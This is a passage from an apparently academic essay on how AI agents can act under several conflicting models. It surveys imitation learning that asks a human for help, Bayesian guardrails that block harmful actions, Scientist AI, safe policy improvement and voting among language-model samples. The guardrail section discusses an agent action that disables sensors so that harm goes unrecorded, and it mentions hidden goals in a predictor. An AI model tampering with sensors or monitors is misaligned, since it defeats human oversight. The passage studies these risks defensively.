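Unlike the open-minded agent, which looks back to the start, the agent in Hammond's (2026) *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* looks forward from its current position. Hammond, whose earlier theorem derived expected utility from consistent behaviour in every finite tree, now considers "enlivened" trees, which gain branches nobody foresaw. He does not assume that anyone could list all the possible branches in advance.

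His illustration is Odysseus and the Sirens. Earlier sailors saw two options, a direct route past the island that would get them home early and a detour that would get them home late. They discovered a third outcome, death on the island, only after they had heard the singing and could no longer leave. The sorceress Circe warned Odysseus of this outcome before he sailed. She also gave him two options he had not thought of, plugging the crew's ears with wax and having himself tied to the mast so that he could listen safely. Both precautions had to be taken before the ship came within earshot.

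A tree can grow in two basic ways. A new subtree may start where a branch seemed to end, as when B arrives after an agent thought it had finished with A. Or an unexpected event may interrupt a branch, as when the seller goes bankrupt between the two bets. Hammond recommends that before each decision the agent discard the parts of the tree it can no longer reach, enrich what remains, and choose the best action in the enriched tree.

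No agent can extend a tree forever, so it has to cut some branches short and estimate what each missing part would be worth, as a chess program scores a position it has no time to analyse further. Hammond uses one number per cut, which presupposes a single complete ranking. An agent with several models would need one number per model. In the two-bet example, it could then approve A without knowing about B, but only if model 2's estimate of the agent's unknown prospects were more than 5 higher with A than without it. Experience might support such an estimate if hedges for A usually turn up. Designers should still be wary, because an overly generous estimate would get almost any bet approved.

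Hammond also warns against sticking to plans. The grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik had a queen move in mind for several turns, played it without checking it against the current position, and allowed checkmate on the next move. An agent whose models approved a policy long ago can take a similar precaution by rebuilding the tree before each action, even when the policy already specifies what to do.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest how to value what the agent cannot describe. They add a catch-all event to the list of possibilities and ask how the agent would judge each option if it were more aware but otherwise unchanged. If it expects to have one of several evaluations v₁, v₂, … after its awareness grows, and its probabilities for events will stay the same, the present value of an option f under the catch-all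 should be their average:

v(f) = Σ P(vᵢ) vᵢ(f).

They defend a more general form of this principle as a way to avoid sure losses over a series of choices. They use similar past decisions as evidence about surprises. They mention a cruder rule from the economists Grant and Quiggin, that the unexpected is always bad, and argue that the right expectation depends on the kind of decision. Their table also has an entry under the catch-all for changing nothing. This matters for a unanimity agent, which is cautious because it treats the status quo as safe. If surprises can hurt an agent that refuses every offer, the models should include that loss.

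### Three ways to limit the damage

A designer can respond to unknown offers by keeping policies short, by replanning with the old policy as the default, or by giving something up for the ability to withdraw.

A short policy covers only offers that the agent can count on. The agent might treat A and B as one policy if the seller has signed a promise to offer B, and it could pay up to 5 for that promise. If offers carry no information and every model ranks the end of each short policy above its beginning, the agent's position improves under every model from one policy to the next. Its exposure is limited to the policy in progress, and planning takes far less computation. However, the agent misses hedges that span two policies. If each policy covers only one offer, this approach is the strict step rule without foresight.

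Replanning keeps longer hedges available. Suppose the agent has taken A as part of the policy of taking both bets. It then realises that the seller may go bankrupt, in which case the agent would still have to pay its losses to the seller's creditors but would not receive its winnings. After revising their priors, both models give bankruptcy a probability of one half, whether or not H is true.

| Next step | Model 1 | Model 2 |
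|---|---|---|
| Take B as planned | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Stop at A | 5.75 | −6.5 |
| Cancel A for a fee of 1 | −1 | −1 |

In hindsight, the agent should not have adopted the policy of taking both bets, but it can no longer refuse A. If it treats its current holdings as the default, model 1 blocks both cancelling and taking B, so the agent is left with A alone, which is worth −6.5 under model 2. If it treats the old policy as the default, both models agree to cancel. Without the right to cancel, they would not agree to stop at A, and the agent would take B. Replanning therefore works best when the agent can also cancel.

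Economists have a general argument for paying for the right to withdraw. In a 1974 paper on preserving the environment, which Hammond cites, Arrow and Fisher observe that a society that has invested too little can invest more later, but one that has invested too much may be unable to undo it. The value of the options that an irreversible decision closes off should therefore count against it. An agent that expects a surprise in one deal out of ten, and expects to lose 10 more in those cases if it cannot withdraw, should pay up to 1 per deal for that right.

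But the unanimity preference applies to precautions too. If one model predicts no surprises, the payment has no benefit under that model, so the agent won't make it on its own, however large the risk of being trapped is under the other models. The agent will make the payment only as part of a package that is better than the status quo under every model. Taking A with the right to cancel it is such a package when q is 0.4. Under Model 1, taking A without that right would be better still, but the package is worth 1.4, compared with 0 for refusing. If no such package is available, a designer who wants the agent's actions to be reversible has to require this through a separate rule.

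## At which level do existing AI designs require agreement?

The AI safety designs closest to the unanimity preference check one action at a time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy from rewards, have compared whole policies with the policy already in use. Developers of language-model agents take votes on single steps and on complete attempts, but mostly to correct random mistakes.

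### Acting only as every model expects a person to act

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Each of its models is a candidate description of her policy, so the models disagree about what she would do and take no view on which results are good. At each step, the agent does the following:

- It ranks the models by their probability, given the choices it has seen her make.
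- It keeps a model if that model's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it.
- It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
- It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself.

Suppose α is 0.1 and four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The agent keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, and the fourth because 0.02 is less than a tenth of 1. If the demonstrator handles email, the next step might look like this:

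| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forward | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 0.3 |

Asking for help is a better default than refusing when one action covers the risk of another. Suppose the demonstrator would take both of Elga's bets, and the models agree that she would take A but disagree about B. The agent takes A and may then have to ask her about B, which she accepts. An agent that refused whenever its models disagreed would take only A.

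The paper's guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models. Let w be the prior probability of that policy, |A| the number of actions, and θ_t the probability that the agent asks for help at step t. Then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, requests for help must become rare, although they may never stop. The true policy stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the agent never chooses an action by itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would.

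Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the agent in charge. The bound is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁹²³ under the demonstrator. They acknowledge that their bounds depend too heavily on w in the worst case and do not know whether better ones exist.

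The AI agent did much better than this in a toy example. It had about half a million models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and a client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the AI agent asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needs a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the AI agent asked for help in about 4% of those steps. But the true policy was one of its models, an assumption that, according to the paper, is often unrealistic for a real person.

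### Blocking an action that one plausible theory calls harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to select models for a guardrail, a check that can block another system's actions. Here the models are theories of how the world works, and each one estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the highest estimate among the leading theories exceeds a threshold C. If it blocks every available action, the agent stops.

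Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over leading theories of P(harm | theory).

The paper's example is a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct member's.

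The paper also gives a simpler rule for independent samples from a fixed distribution. The rule multiplies each theory's probability by that theory's estimate of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Once the agent has enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the result includes no bound on how much data is needed. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent samples from a fixed distribution.

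The paper tests both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent had 1,024 theories about the levers and up to 25 pulls in each of 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. It usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, at the overcautious end of the range.

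The experiment also shows a problem with checking each action separately. A guardrail that knew the true theory still allowed many explosions when C was 0.1. According to the paper, 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing harm have a 93% chance of causing it at least once. Keeping that chance at 10% would require a threshold of about 0.4% per action. A designer who cares about total risk must therefore set a limit for the whole policy, even if the guardrail enforces it one action at a time.

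Blocking actions based on the highest estimate of harm helps most when evidence cannot settle the disagreement. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot favour either one. But the second theory predicts no harm from an action that disables the sensors. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the leading set until the sensors first fail. If tampering is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

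### Scientist AI

Bengio's later work keeps the check on each action but changes how the system makes its estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and reject risky actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, approximates a single Bayesian posterior. A separate deployment layer then decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or check it against a guardrail first. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty of a software patch before an agent can deploy it.

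A single posterior prediction is an average over theories, so a high estimate of harm under one theory does not always block an action. Suppose two theories have a combined probability of 0.98 and both put the chance of harm at 0.001, while a third theory with probability 0.02 puts it at 0.9. The average is about 0.019, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. The 2024 rule would block it if α were 0.01, because the third theory would then be in the leading set. The deployment layer could also block it by checking the probability of harm under each leading theory separately, but it would then need to find those theories and would share the 2024 rule's overcaution.

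LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works on Scientist AI, says that the safety case for the Predictor covers the risk of it developing hidden goals and rests on assumptions. The safety case doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. A predictor with no hidden goals could still give too little weight to the one theory that correctly predicts a disaster.

### Replacing a policy only with a better one

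A company or hospital often has data from the policy it already follows and wants a better one without risking a worse one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make the current policy the default, which they call the baseline. Their models are all the ways the world might respond to each action that lie within a margin of error around an estimate from the data. If ρ(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under model ξ, their method looks for the policy that achieves

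max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(baseline, ξ)].

The baseline policy has a score of zero, so the best score is never negative. If the best score is positive, the new policy beats the baseline in every model. The method applies the strict policy rule and, among the policies that pass, picks the one with the largest guaranteed gain.

The formula compares both policies under the same model each time. A common but cruder test compares the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline earns 10 under one model and −10 under another, while a new policy earns 11 and −9. The new policy earns 1 more under each model, but the cruder test rejects it because −9 is less than 10, and would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself.

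The more accurate comparison is hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding the model under which a given policy does worst relative to the baseline. Their set of models is rectangular, which usually means worst-case planning takes little computation, but here both policies have to be evaluated under the same model. The problem becomes easy if the designer knows exactly how the world responds to the baseline's actions, because the baseline then has the same value in every model.

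Their approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge. They tested it on a simulated website, where actions affect how customers use the site and how satisfied they are, and on a simulated battery used to buy and sell electricity. On the website, when data were scarce, the algorithm did much better than the alternatives because it kept the baseline policy wherever the estimates were poor. Optimising for the estimated model alone could give a policy much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results are averages of only five runs.

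### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, criticise the assumption that the baseline's transitions are known exactly, because it ignores all uncertainty if the baseline sometimes tries every action. Their method works from one estimated model and counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-sampled actions.

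Suppose the baseline goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and up with 0.2, and the data contain only three examples of going up. The new policy also goes up with probability 0.2, regardless of the estimate, and gives the other 0.8 to either left or right. A variant may reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but never increase it. It has no safety guarantee, though it was often safer in the experiments.

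This method combines the two levels. It decides whether to copy the baseline separately for each action in each state, but it chooses among whole policies and includes the copied actions when it calculates each policy's value. If it was going to copy a baseline that refuses bet B, it would not accept bet A for the sake of a later gain from B. An agent that approves a whole policy and then checks each step against what it currently holds could accept A for that gain and then refuse B.

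With high probability, the method's policy scores no more than a stated margin below the baseline, but guaranteeing a small margin takes an enormous amount of data. In a test on a grid with 25 squares and four actions, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. By the paper's formula, about 8 million examples of each action in each square are enough for 95% confidence that the method's policy scores at most 0.1 below the baseline.

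In practice, a threshold of 20 was enough for safe results on the grid and near-optimal ones with large datasets. Laroche and colleagues generated data and trained a policy 100,000 times to measure rare failures. Ordinary learning improved the average result but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, because it relied on actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. In a helicopter simulation with neural networks, ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average. Baseline bootstrapping improved the average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst tenth of the runs. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), reports that a softer version of the rule improved safety and average performance in its tests.

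A high count shows that the agent has seen an action many times, but not that all plausible theories predict the same effects for it. Both theories about the sensors would fit any amount of data collected while the sensors worked.

### Votes among copies of a language model

Agents built on language models usually vote in a simpler way. The developer runs the same model several times on the same input, and the answers vary because its output is partly random. The agent then uses the most common answer.

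Voting on each step can make a long task much more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that samples answers to each step until one leads by k votes. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability 0.9 and all wrong votes favour the same answer. Without voting, an agent would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million steps. If each step requires a lead of eight votes, a standard calculation gives about a 2% chance of any mistake in the whole task, with an average of roughly ten votes per step. Keeping the same chance over a task ten times as long would require a lead only about one vote larger.

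Web browsing has no such neat steps, and voting helps less. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 165 tasks from the benchmark WebArena-Lite and 300 from another, Online-Mind2Web. At each step they sampled several actions from one language model and took the most common. They also tried arbiters, which are further runs of the same model that read the proposed actions and choose one.

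| Method at each step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority of 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| Majority of 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| 5 samples, 10 arbiters | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |

Ten votes per step cost almost ten times as much as one sample and gained 4.4 percentage points on WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, more votes made the agent worse, though those figures come from a single run. The decline was probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. Arbiters helped most when the votes were divided and sometimes overruled a correct consensus, so Lee and colleagues propose calling them only when the votes are close. They also tested agents that plan before acting, but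 taking more samples of plans and actions did not reliably improve the results either.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a second language model, the selector, which picks one of four or eight actions that the first model, the proposer, suggests at each turn. This improved success on tasks in a computer terminal by 5–10%. Alone, the two proposers solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks, and the two selectors about 88% and 82%. At least part of the gain may therefore come from the selectors' better judgement. Even with a selector's help, the weaker proposer solved far fewer tasks than either selector did alone.

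Other designs take a vote across complete attempts. In 2024, *Aviary* reported that taking the most common final answer improved one agent's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on SeqQA, a set of biology questions. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to group equivalent answers and choose one from the largest group. For coding tasks, it instead runs each attempt's code against the tests and records whether most attempts passed. This measures the agent's consistency, but an agent that cannot see the tests could not use this method to choose an answer.

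A vote on complete attempts also differs from a vote on a policy, because an attempt is a single path through the decision tree and the vote comes after the agent has acted. Bhandari and colleagues point out that running several attempts in parallel requires several copies of the environment, which an agent working on someone's own computer does not have. The models would have to compare what the agent would do in situations that may never arise to agree on a policy beforehand.

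### Random errors and conflicting views

Voting among copies of a language model works when mistakes are random, because the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. It can't correct a mistake that the copies share. If a misconception makes the same wrong answer appear 60% of the time, requiring a lead of eight votes selects that answer about 96% of the time, and requiring a larger lead selects it even more often.

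Unlike the strict step rule, a majority vote also lets an action go ahead when a minority opposes it. Suppose 70% of samples treat H as unlikely and vote for bet A, while 30% treat H as likely and vote against it. With enough samples, a majority vote will almost always accept A, whereas the strict step rule would block A if even one model opposed it. The success rates of voting agents are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it required genuinely different models to agree.

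The restaurant and slot-machine experiments come closer, because their models describe the demonstrator or the world differently. But both experiments included the true model, and neither tested whether the models could agree on a pair of actions that they would reject one at a time. A language-model experiment could test this by giving each copy different evidence about H and offering Elga's bets, first one at a time and then as a whole plan.
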